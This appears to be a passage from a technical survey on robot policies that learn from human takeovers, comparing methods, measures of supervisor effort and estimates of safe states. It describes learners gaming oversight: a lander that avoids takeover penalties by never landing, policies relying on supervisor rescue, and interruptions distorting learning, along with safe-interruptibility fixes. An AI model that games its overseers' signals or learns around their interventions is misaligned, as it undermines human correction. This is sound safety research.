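BEE averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT and 42.1% for DSRL, which cannot use corrections. For phone charging and cloth aligning, the success rates cover only the final, precise part of the task. RLT eventually reached about 97% on phone charging but needed roughly three times as much data as BEE. On the same task, imitation learning with DAgger lowered the VLA's success rate from 90% to 63%, much as HG-DAgger had made ROVE's humanoid worse.

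Treating all dimensions alike made no difference to BEE's success at phone charging but greatly reduced it at snack hanging. When the correction model did not receive the VLA's proposed action as input, BEE did worse at snack hanging than a version trained directly on the raw corrections. This is further evidence for logging the proposed action as well as the executed one.

However, corrections can be consistent without being good. If an operator always approached the socket at the same poor angle, the correction model would predict little variation, and BEE would hold the policy most tightly to that mistake. If two skilled operators used different techniques, their corrections would look inconsistent, and BEE would relax the limit. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work.

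## How many takeovers the methods need

On the phone-charging task, BEE's operators controlled the robot for 12% of the steps. This percentage does not show how often they took over or how long they watched. Other papers report the number of takeovers, the number of human-controlled steps or the minutes of training, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Measures of human effort

The drifting-car log, at ten steps a second, gives a different figure for each measure.

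| Measure | Drifting-car log | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 1 | How long each one lasts |
| Human-controlled steps | 15 of 65 (23%) | Watching and switching |
| Time under human control | 1.5 seconds | Watching and switching |
| Total supervised time | 6.5 seconds | How much of it the person spent driving |

The gap between these measures widens as the policy improves. If the car needed one such takeover per hour, the supervisor would control it for only 15 steps but would have to watch for the whole hour.

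Switching also takes effort. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, a method in which the robot asks for help, define the supervisor's burden in a run as

B = C · (L + I).

C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of human-controlled steps in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the human and back, measured in steps. If L is 20, the single 15-step takeover in the log has a burden of 35. Five takeovers of three steps each would have a burden of 115 for the same amount of driving. The formula does not include the time the human spends watching.

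### What the experiments report

The table gives each experiment's human effort in the units its researchers used.

| Source | Task | Starting data | Human effort | Result | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Following sidewalks | None | 1,926 takeovers in 17.4 km | 87.5 m between takeovers | Human |
| Zhu and colleagues | Highway driving (simulated) | Pretrained policy and human driving | Over 2,200 takeovers | 34% of runs ended early | Human |
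| Zhu and colleagues | Controlling a humanoid (simulated) | Pretrained policy and expert runs | 150 takeovers | Reward of 3,863 | Program |
| Spencer and colleagues | Sharp turn with a small car | 1 demonstration | 311 human-controlled steps of 1,120 | Consistently avoided collisions | Human |
| Hoque and colleagues | Putting a ring over a cylinder (simulated) | 30 demonstrations | 0.88 takeovers per successful episode | 73% success | Human |
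| Luo and colleagues | Inserting a peg | 5 mediocre demonstrations | 20 minutes in all | 20 of 20 attempts | Human |
| Peng and colleagues | Travelling down a corridor | None | About 7 minutes of supervision | 85–100% in four tests | Human |
| Zhao and colleagues | Charging a phone | VLA trained on demonstrations | 12% of steps | 100% on the final stage | Human |

Only the first three rows give a total number of takeovers. Neither Luo and colleagues (RLIF) nor Peng and colleagues (PVP4Real) report how many takeovers their physical robots needed. Their times are not directly comparable either, because RLIF's 20 minutes include resets and computation and PVP4Real's seven minutes do not.

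Hoque and colleagues' figure covers only successful episodes, which probably needed less help than the failures. Training lasted 10,000 steps and successful episodes averaged about 104 steps, so there would have been about 85 takeovers if every episode had succeeded. But they also report a switching rate of 1.94%, which would mean about 190 takeovers if it applies to all 10,000 steps.

The rows can't be ranked because the tasks, starting data and measures of success all differ. Many of the counts also reflect how much data the researchers chose to collect, not the minimum the method needed. For example, Zhu and colleagues limited the humanoid to 150 takeovers because every method came close to the expert with more, but collected over 2,200 on the highway because the policy did badly there at first.

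### Strict and passive supervisors

The same policy may need more or fewer takeovers depending on who supervises it. Spencer and colleagues tested this in their driving simulation. They gave the simulated supervisor five thresholds for taking over, from −1 (strict) to 1 (passive), and measured the policy's error after 200 steps.

The strict and passive supervisors both slowed learning. The strict supervisor did more of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. An even stricter one would never give up control, which would turn the method into behaviour cloning. The passive supervisor let the car make mistakes but gave too few corrections.

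The best threshold in this simulation is not a general rule. The program scored actions consistently, and the researchers acknowledge that a person can't adjust their strictness so precisely. The best threshold also depends on the training method. RLIF, for example, can benefit from a strict supervisor, who lets fewer useless policies avoid takeovers.

HG-DAgger learns less from late takeovers, so a supervisor who waits longer before taking over may do so less often in each run but need more runs to teach the same behaviour.

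### Adding more corrections

Researchers can isolate the effect of quantity by training the same policy on different amounts of data from a single set of corrections. The TRANSIC test described earlier did this, and doubling the data improved the residual method but made IWR worse.

The evidence for VLAs is less direct. *ROVE*'s success rates rose over three rounds of corrections, but the policy changed after every round, so the operators were correcting different mistakes in each round. The increase therefore reflects both more data and newer data.

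Where people correct the robot also matters. *PathTime-VLA* (2026), which trains a robot's path and timing separately, found that corrections helped most at the execution bottleneck. After cloning and DAgger-style corrections, the robot succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts across three tasks, so more corrections could have added little to the success rate. Further training based on outcomes raised the total only to 58 but made successful attempts faster.

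Another way to reduce the number of takeovers is to learn more from each one. Bahety and colleagues argue that a method that treats corrections as ordinary training examples needs enough of them from similar states. In *OopsieRecover*, a person who corrects a mistake, such as failing to close a lid, also describes the intended behaviour in words. A vision-language model then proposes explanations of what mattered. The system tests these explanations and uses the results to steer the VLA in related situations without retraining it.

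### What interaction saves in theory

Whether takeovers save effort compared with demonstrations depends on what one counts. Foster and colleagues count whole runs. Suppose an expert demonstrates n runs, R is the largest possible total reward in a run, and the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies. Cloning then falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With R = 100, 1,000 possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 850 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of no more than 10.

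The proof that interaction gives no general advantage uses problems in which every method falls short by an amount proportional to H/n, where H is the length of a run. This holds even when a wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1 if the expert acts from the next step on.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that runs are the wrong unit. When DAgger's expert labels a run of 1,000 steps, the learner receives 1,000 labels before it can update. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state and updates the policy immediately. After N labels, its shortfall is at most roughly

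μH · log|Π| / N,

where μ is the same quantity as u in Ross and colleagues' bound, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. If an interactive label costs k times as much as one step of a demonstration, cloning on the same budget has the bound

RH · log|Π| / (kN).

STAGGER's guarantee is therefore better when k is well below R/μ. If a run is worth up to 1,000 and an expert can always limit the damage from a wrong action to 5, STAGGER has the better guarantee unless its labels cost around 200 times as much. If one mistake can lose the run's full value, as it can beside a cliff, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

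Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated robots, using trained networks as experts. STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to approach the expert's performance, and on several robots it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks, controlling a four-legged robot and a one-legged hopper.

However, their calculation ignores the time spent running the robot. STAGGER uses a new run for every label, so with runs of 1,000 steps, 1,200 labels would take 1.2 million steps. At ten steps a second, a safety driver would have to watch the robot for more than 33 hours. The theory also assumes that the learner chooses a state at random, whereas in a takeover the human decides when to act and labels several consecutive steps. Li and Zhang note that labeling consecutive steps together may take less effort than labeling the same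 states separately, and leave this case to future work.

They also show why it helps to start with demonstrations. In one constructed example, the expert walks along a cliff edge and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong step at the edge is fatal, while a wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits, so demonstrations alone do not show how to leave it. An interactive learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much else. Demonstrations of walking along the edge, plus a few queries in the rest area, solve both problems.

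In the simulated robot tasks, a suitable mix of demonstrated steps and interactive labels also did better than either alone when each label counted as two demonstrated steps toward the annotation budget.

### RLIF's sample bound

Luo and colleagues give a separate bound for learning from a takeover penalty. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of recorded steps sufficient to come within ε of the best possible value is

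S · C_exp / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

S is the number of possible states. C_exp measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy does, so it is large if that policy often visits states that are rare in the data. Halving ε quadruples the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, 100 states, C_exp = 2 and ε = 1, the expression gives 200 million steps. The real robot took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg, or at most 12,000 steps at ten steps a second.

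Because the bound omits constants, 200 million is not a prediction, but the bound clearly can't explain the robot's speed. The bound also grows with the number of states, S, and the robot's camera images allow far too many states for it to be useful.

The bound counts steps, whoever controls them, so it does not give a number of takeovers either. Its ε measures the shortfall in avoiding takeovers, not in completing the task. The proof also assumes that more than half the data come from the reference policy. This assumption becomes less realistic as the learned policy improves and people take over less often.

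### Why fewer takeovers may not mean better driving

The takeover rate can fall because the supervisor has become more tolerant. Suppose the car repeatedly drifts for 12 steps and then corrects itself, and each step of drift adds 1 to the supervisor's running total. A supervisor with a tolerance of 9 takes over every time. If that tolerance rises to 19 during training, the takeovers stop, although the car drives as before.

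Fatigue or growing trust could cause this change. A policy may also avoid takeovers by doing nothing useful, as RLIF's lunar lander did by staying in the air. A lower takeover rate is more convincing alongside a separate measure of success. On the real-robot tasks, for example, BEE had both the lowest intervention rate and the highest success rate of the methods tested.

Rare dangers are harder to rule out. Suppose each run has the same probability p of a takeover, and n independent runs pass without one. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

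(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 runs without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such runs. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, giving 15% for 20 runs when the exact bound is 13.9%.

The runs must all use the same policy, so runs from earlier training rounds do not count. They must also represent the conditions in which the car will drive, because three hundred trips along a dry road provide little evidence of how it will drive on ice.

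The calculation puts an upper bound on the rate of takeovers, which can differ from the rate of dangerous runs. If the supervisor notices only half of the dangerous runs, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous runs is about 6/n. Fewer takeovers late in training are therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks for dangerous runs the supervisor missed.

### When the robot asks for help

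Letting the robot decide when to switch can free the person from constant watching. Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger to ask for help when the state is unfamiliar or when a learned value function predicts that the robot is unlikely to complete the task. The robot detects an unfamiliar state when several policies trained on different samples of the data disagree about what to do. The value function can identify a difficult grasp even if the robot has seen many similar ones.

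The user sets a target for how often the robot should ask for a takeover. A target of 1% sets each threshold at the level that 1% of previously visited states exceed. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the predicted risk falls below its median. This makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

The researchers compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take over, and with two earlier methods in which the robot decides. With SafeDAgger, the robot asks for help when it predicts a large difference between its action and the human's. With LazyDAgger, it does the same but waits longer before taking back control. For the ring task from the earlier table, the human effort figures are averages per successful training episode.

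| Method | Takeovers | Human-controlled steps | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human-controlled steps. Its burden under Hoque and colleagues' formula is lower only if each switch counts for more than about 38 human-controlled steps. But with HG-DAgger, the person also had to watch the robot for 97 steps per episode. If watching a step takes at least a quarter as much effort as controlling one, ThriftyDAgger is less work even if switching takes no effort.

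The extra human data could explain the higher success rate in this test, so the test doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that ThriftyDAgger's takeovers are as informative as those a human would choose. A cable-routing test with a real surgical robot is a fairer comparison because the human effort was nearly equal. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

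A robot that decides when to ask for help can also fail to ask when it needs it. Even with a human available after training, LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts at the ring task. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20, but by the calculation above, either could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

Letting the machine decide when to involve a human also did better in the newer comparison. AGSA, which uses a trained gate to decide, needed human involvement in about 40% as many training steps as RLIF.

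### One supervisor, several robots

Watching robots constantly becomes less practical as their number grows. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots on the ring task for 350 time steps. Participants played a card-matching game between requests when using the three methods in which the robots asked for help, but only monitored the robots when using HG-DAgger.

| Method | Takeovers | Human-controlled steps | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
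|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than HG-DAgger's, even though its supervisors were playing a game while supervising. SafeDAgger, which interrupted people most often, completed the fewest tasks. These counts include tasks where a human helped, so they measure how well the person and robots worked together, not how good the policies had become.

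Even with ThriftyDAgger, a person supervising three robots spent about half of the time controlling one of them. Each robot needed the person's control for about 60 of the 350 available steps, so one person could support fewer than six such robots even if no two ever needed help at once. In practice, requests overlap, and each of the three robots was idle for an average of 26 steps while waiting for help.

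EIL assumes that a supervisor who doesn't intervene approves of what the robot is doing. This assumption can fail when one person supervises several robots, because a supervisor who is controlling one robot or doing an unrelated task has not approved what the others are doing.

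## Whether the policy learns where safe states end

The aim of training with takeovers is to let the supervisor eventually stop watching. By then the policy may have learned up to three abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | Test without a supervisor |
|---|---|
| Recovering from trouble | Start the car in a bad state and count how often it gets back to a safe one |
| Staying out of trouble | Start the car normally and count how often it enters a bad state |
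| Estimating where trouble begins | Mark states as safe or unsafe in advance, then compare the marks with what happens |

A policy can have one of these without the others. The policy in EIL's counterexample recovers perfectly but gets into trouble on every run. A policy that always keeps to the middle of the lane may steer badly once a gust of wind pushes the car to the edge. The estimate is useful because it can trigger an alarm, a stop or a request for help before anything goes wrong. A test of the estimate has to count false alarms as well as missed dangers, because an estimate that marks every state as unsafe never misses a danger.

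### HG-DAgger's doubt threshold

HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to estimate the permitted set. The policy of Kelly and colleagues is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and to disagree elsewhere. The researchers call the disagreement "doubt":

d = √(v_steering² + v_speed²),

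where each v is the variance of the networks' proposals.

The algorithm logs the doubt at each takeover. The threshold, τ, is the average of the last quarter of the log, because earlier entries come from policies that were less like the finished one. The estimated permitted set contains every situation in which the doubt is no higher than τ.

Because τ is an average, the supervisor will have taken over in some situations that the estimate marks as permitted. If the doubts at the last four takeovers were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, τ would be 0.4, and the takeovers at 0.2 and 0.3 would fall inside the estimated set.

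Kelly and colleagues tested the estimate in simulation by starting the finished policy in awkward positions without a supervisor. The car started less than 8 metres, or at most two seconds of driving, behind the nearest obstacle in each lane, and pointed up to 15 degrees off course.

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
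| Outside the estimated set | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Starts inside the set led to about a twelfth as many collisions and a twentieth as many departures as starts outside it. These ratios are uncertain. Starts inside the set had identical collision and departure rates, which suggests that both rates rest on only a few events. The starting positions also covered a band 12 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide, so some starts may have been off the road. Those would be easy to flag and would raise the departure rate among flagged starts.

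Even so, doubt clearly helped to predict where this policy would drive badly, though those are not quite the same places where the supervisor would want to take over. Networks that learned from the same driver can all make the same mistake, which keeps the doubt low.

The researchers also used a policy trained on the real car to draw risk maps of the road ahead, marking each point as safe or risky according to the doubt there. They compared the maps with the space that was actually free, meaning on the road and outside other vehicles. Over 40 random obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they examined. In their example, a slightly higher threshold marked dangerous places as safe, and a slightly lower one marked safe places as dangerous.

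Kelly and colleagues note that this comparison has a weakness, because a collision is already inevitable in some free space. The road a metre in front of a parked car is free, so a map that marks it as safe is counted as correct, even though a car arriving there at speed can't stop in time. The maps therefore show that the threshold roughly locates the obstacles, but they don't show that it gives enough warning to avoid them.

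Kelly and colleagues left it to future work to use the threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller. Later methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, use a learned estimate to decide when to call for help. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes another, AIM, which learns a value function that approximates the human's rule for taking over. The survey reports tests of AIM in simulated driving and grid worlds.

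### Actions that make a takeover inevitable

A proper boundary must exclude states from which trouble is unavoidable. Pronovost and colleagues define such a boundary in the theory behind RIFT. They call an action admissible in a state if some policy that never triggers a takeover can reach that state and choose that action. They state in Lemma 3 that, if at least one takeover-free policy exists, the takeover-free policies are exactly those that choose only admissible actions.

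An action can fail this test without itself triggering a takeover. For example, a supervisor might watch a car approach an icy bend and take over only when it skids.

```
              slow down                  steer
Open road ----------------> Slow bend ----------> Open road
    |
    | keep speed
    v
Fast bend ----------------> Skid ---------------> Takeover
            steer or brake         any action
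```

We can find the admissible actions by working backwards. Every action in the skid triggers a takeover, so none is admissible. In the fast bend, neither steering nor braking triggers a takeover, but both lead to the skid, so they are inadmissible too. Keeping speed on the open road is also inadmissible because it leads to the fast bend, where no action is admissible. The boundary therefore lies at the choice between slowing down and keeping speed, two steps before the takeover.

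RLIF and RIFT rely on the critic to propagate the penalty back to the earlier choice, rather than calculating this set. The lunar-lander results measure how often the craft landed, so they don't show how accurately the critic separates admissible actions from inadmissible ones.

The definition also depends on the supervisor's judgement. If the supervisor never notices a danger, actions that lead to it count as admissible. In the eight-person study in *Q-OIL*, people tended to take over when progress stalled, so a harmless pause could count as inadmissible. If the supervisor sometimes takes over for no reason, wherever the car is, no policy avoids takeovers and the lemma doesn't apply.

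### Late takeovers

A method that puts the boundary at the point of takeover would put it at the skid. Slow reactions add to this error. Suppose a supervisor wants the car to stay at least a metre from the edge of the road but needs a second to react. If the car is drifting sideways at half a metre per second, it will be only 50 cm from the edge when the supervisor takes over, and 60 cm will look acceptable in the log.

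Working backwards corrects only part of the error. If the car swerves to within 70 cm of the edge and returns in less than a second, the supervisor has no time to act. No takeover follows, so the swerve is admissible by the lemma's definition, even though the supervisor would have stopped it given more time.

An estimate used to call for help must also allow for the time a person needs to take over. *Physical AI* points out that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. An alarm 1.5 seconds before a car leaves the road is too late if the driver needs two seconds to respond.

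### Inferring a supervisor's safe set

People also intervene too early. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a supervisor mentally simulates where a robot is going and steps in when the robot seems unable to avoid an obstacle by a comfortable margin. The supervisor may underestimate how sharply the robot can turn, and so step in while it is still safe.

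Their method describes each state x by a value, V(x), which is the closest the robot will come to an obstacle if it steers as well as it can. A negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. The method assumes that a person intervenes around some fixed value μ, with random error:

V(x) ~ N(μ, σ²).

The best estimate of μ is the average of V over the points where the person intervened. To allow for misjudgement, the researchers calculated V for a range of possible turning rates and chose the rate that made the person's interventions most probable. This is the rate at which V varies least across interventions.

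Twelve people took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers 11. Each first drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots heading for obstacles and chose when to intervene, which gave 440 intervention points. They then supervised teams of robots that each failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. When a robot seemed not to have detected an obstacle, the person could remove it, which is an intervention but not a takeover because the person does not drive the robot.

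Each team avoided the obstacles it detected by staying within one of three safe sets. An intervention was unnecessary if the robots had already detected the obstacle.

| Safe set used by the robots | Earlier interventions that fall inside it | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| True turning rate | 397 of 440 | 12.5 |
| Inferred from the person's interventions | 220 of 440 (expected) | 7.3 |
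| True turning rate, obstacles treated as twice their size | 115 of 440 | 4.7 |

In the first part, about 90% of interventions came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. A learner that treated the state at each of these interventions as the boundary of the safe states would be far too cautious.

The inferred set led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the true one (p = 0.03). Based on the earlier interventions, the model predicted that needless interventions would fall to 55% of their original number, close to the actual 58%.

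But treating obstacles as twice as large worked at least as well. The difference between that set and the inferred one was not significant, and participants did not prefer either. The experiment shows that takeover points contain usable information about a supervisor's boundary, but it does not show that learning each person's boundary is better than adding a generous margin for everyone.

### Boundaries that depend on the vehicle

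A boundary learned on one vehicle may be wrong for another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* for a related method, which uses safe demonstrations instead of takeovers to infer what an expert avoids. An expert who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which the vehicle cannot avoid hitting it. Neither kind of state appears in the demonstrations, so the learner cannot tell them apart and marks both as forbidden.

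The size of the forbidden region depends on how well the vehicle can turn and change speed. Qadri and colleagues compared two simulated cars, one with about twice the control range of the other, and inferred a larger forbidden region for the less agile car. An agile car that treated this larger region as forbidden would avoid many places where it could drive safely.

Their proof does not cover takeovers, but the same difficulty probably applies. A supervisor used to a heavy van will take over earlier than one used to a small car with good brakes. The log records where each supervisor took over, but not the obstacle they were trying to avoid.

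Engineers use learned boundaries in safety filters, which monitor a policy and override actions that would lead to failure. No safety filter from 2025 or 2026 seems to have learned its boundary from takeovers. Recent filters often learn from observations that people have labelled as failures or not. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows that these yes-or-no labels can leave a filter unable, until the last moment, to judge which actions are safer, because the learned safety value changes abruptly at the boundary. A takeover is also a yes-or-no label, so a filter trained directly on takeovers would probably have the same weakness. McPherson and colleagues avoid this weakness by using V, which falls gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle.

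### Predicting the next takeover

A more common approach is to train a network to predict takeovers and let its output influence the robot. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) already describes earlier work in which a classifier trained on human input detected unsafe states, and a policy learned from demonstrations then took control.

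The result depends heavily on which steps count as positive examples. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) labels a step 1 if the human is in control and 0 otherwise. In the drifting-car log, this rule would mark steps 50 to 64 as needing intervention and all 20 steps of the drift as fine, so the classifier would learn to recognise a car that a human is already rescuing.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, tested this directly on a humanoid robot. They trained one classifier on the steps during human corrections and another on the five steps before each correction began. The robot then ran alone ten times. The first classifier never fired, and the second fired in every run.

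This is strong evidence for training on the run-up, but a classifier can fire in every run without being accurate. The robot's original policies completed between 17% and 58% of attempts, depending on the task, so some of the ten runs may have needed no correction. When the task was to insert a marker into a groove, the second classifier recognised 17 of 36 corrections it had not trained on. Its average precision was 0.137, compared with 0.037 for guessing.

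Recognising trouble also did not ensure that the robot could recover from it. When the classifier switched on a policy that copied the human's corrections, the robot succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, compared with 12 of 36 with no corrections. When it switched on a policy trained with a task reward, the robot succeeded in 27 of 36. For this policy, the human corrections limited the directions the robot explored, and the reward determined its final behaviour.

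Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use predicted takeovers to shape the policy during training. Their system, WHIRL, controls a robot arm with a dexterous hand. A network predicts what will happen one step ahead, and alongside ordinary reinforcement learning the policy favours actions that score highly on

r − d − 0.4p − u,

where r is the predicted reward, d the probability that the attempt ends, p the probability of a takeover and u the network's uncertainty. The takeover probability affects only the policy, not the critic, so the operator's habits do not directly change the estimated value of each state.

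Because the network predicts only one step ahead, its positive examples in the drifting-car log would be steps 49 to 63. Only step 49 belongs to the run-up, so these examples contain little direct evidence of how a drift begins.

Yin and colleagues tested the finished policies without human corrections, though an operator could stop the robot in an emergency. Across five tasks, WHIRL succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts, compared with 93 for a similar method without the predictive network. This is evidence of the second ability, staying out of trouble, but only in familiar conditions, because objects started within the same area as in training.

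It is less clear how much the takeover predictions contributed. When the researchers removed only that term on two tasks, the robot needed human help for longer during training, but they do not report how the removal affected success without help or how accurate the predictions were. They trained each method once per task, with the same operator throughout, and warn that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

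### Inferring the reason for a takeover

All these estimates link takeovers to particular states, and a new scene may contain none of those states. OopsieRecover, from Bahety and colleagues, avoids this problem by turning the person's explanation of a correction into a separate program that steers the VLA.

1. The person corrects the robot and describes the problem, for example that the mug must stay clear of the coffee machine.
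2. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, identifies the objects involved. The system tracks their positions in three dimensions before and during the correction.
3. The model writes a short program with a gate, which determines when the rule applies, and a cost, which measures how badly the robot is breaking it.
4. The system checks the program against the recorded takeovers, and the model revises it if it fails.

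The program's score is the cost when the gate is on and zero otherwise. The main check is that the average score was higher before the takeover than during the correction. If the robot carried on alone after the handback, the score during that period must also have been lower than before the takeover.

The threshold is the lowest score in the run-up while the gate was on. Suppose the score is 0 when the mug is 5 cm from the machine and rises by 1 for each centimetre closer. If the mug was 4, 3 and 2 cm away in the steps before the takeover, the scores were 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1. In later runs the system will act as soon as the mug is less than 4 cm away, even though the person waited until it was closer. Using the lowest score therefore partly makes up for late takeovers. But if the run-up window is too long, it may include good behaviour, which would lower the threshold and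 cause false alarms.

In a new scene, the vision-language model finds the corresponding objects and the system recalculates the score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the VLA proposes several movements, and the system predicts the effects of each and picks the movement with the lowest cost.

Bahety and colleagues tested this on three simulated kitchen tasks with five to eight corrections each. Fine-tuning the VLA on the same corrections, as HG-DAgger does, helped when the robot started exactly where the person had corrected it, but not when the objects or the room changed. OopsieRecover did significantly better than every other method in both harder conditions. On three real-robot tasks, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next best method.

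Another test comes close to measuring the third ability. The system learned from a single correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and prevented the collision every time.

Ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Every trial was headed for a collision, so the test didn't measure how often the system would interfere needlessly. The test also covered only one kind of mistake, which a person had already named. The method cannot express rules about things it can't observe, such as how hard the robot is pressing. If none of the VLA's proposed movements avoids the danger, the system has no safe movement to choose.

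### Tests with the supervisor removed

Many of the policies described earlier drove without a supervisor after training, some on roads not used in training. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real car learned from takeovers for about 80,000 steps, until it could complete its training route without human intervention. The researchers then tested it on a second route. Such tests measure whether the car avoids danger. They provide little evidence about recovery, because a good policy seldom needs to recover, and they do not check any estimate of where safe states end.

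Far fewer experiments start near danger. Kelly and colleagues did this in simulation, on the same kind of road as in training. Bahety and colleagues did it in new scenes, but with a frozen policy and a separate program to steer it. None of the experiments discussed here starts a real car close to danger, on an unfamiliar road, with nobody ready to correct it.

The obvious reason is that the car might crash. Kelly and colleagues' setup, in which a real car drives among simulated obstacles, would avoid that risk. Researchers could choose a position a few metres from a simulated obstacle, record whether the policy's estimate marks it as safe, then start the car there and see whether it avoids the obstacle.

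## What training teaches the policy about being overridden

A policy that recognises danger well can still fail without its supervisor. When the supervisor takes over during training, the policy is trained only on the improved outcome, not on what would have followed from its own choice. It may therefore adapt to the supervisor's interventions as well as to road conditions.

### A shortcut that pays only under supervision

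Suppose a car can take a safe road, which scores 6, or a shortcut. Half the time the shortcut is clear and scores 10. Otherwise it leads to a danger that only the supervisor can escape, perhaps with a brake that the policy doesn't control. A trip scores 8 if the supervisor rescues the car and −100 if it crashes. The table gives the average score for each road under different training signals.

| Training signal | Safe road | Shortcut |
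|---|---|---|
| Task reward, with a supervisor | 6 | 9 |
| Task reward, without a supervisor | 6 | −45 |
| Task reward, minus 7 per takeover | 6 | 5.5 |
| Only a penalty of 1 per takeover | 0 | −0.5 |
| The same penalty, but the supervisor can't see the shortcut | 0 | 0 |

A learner that maximises its reward under supervision chooses the shortcut. Once the supervisor leaves, it crashes on half its trips. A penalty of p per takeover lowers the shortcut's average reward to 9 − p/2, so the safe road earns more when p is above 6.

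The last row shows the weakness of using takeovers as the only penalty, as RLIF does. A shortcut the human doesn't see scores the same as the safe road, even if it ends in a crash. Similarly, the lunar lander that never landed scored as well as one that did.

Relying on rescue also requires a dependable supervisor. If the supervisor rescues the car with probability q, the shortcut averages 54q − 45, which exceeds 6 only when q is above 94.4%. A policy trained under near-perfect supervision is therefore vulnerable to a small lapse later, since the shortcut averages only 3.6 at q = 90%.

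If the policy could learn the rescue manoeuvre itself, the shortcut would be worth 9 with or without a supervisor, so choosing it would not mean relying on the supervisor.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to stop interruptions from distorting what a machine learns. Their example has the opposite bias from the shortcut. A warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but a person shuts it down whenever it is caught in the rain. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

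In their model, the machine draws its action from

θ_t I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) · π(a | s).

Here π is the learner's policy, π_INT is the policy that replaces it when the learner is interrupted, and I(s) is how strongly state s calls for an interruption. The factor θ_t limits how often interruptions happen and rises toward 1 during training.

The learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule for θ_t lets it learn to do as well as the best uninterrupted policy once interruptions stop. In other words, it must learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The definition assumes that the reward describes the task correctly.

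Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, moves its estimate for the current action toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state, s′. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses

r + γQ(s′, a_next),

where a_next is the action the machine carries out next. During a takeover, that is the human's action. Sarsa therefore counts on the rescue when it values the shortcut, whereas Q-learning counts only on the best action it could take itself.

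Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their counterexample is a machine that can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step or move between two places for a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. But if interruptions that give no reward occur on at least half the visits to the second place, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Their "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change to Sarsa's update, drawing the next action from the learner's own policy regardless of what the machine actually did.

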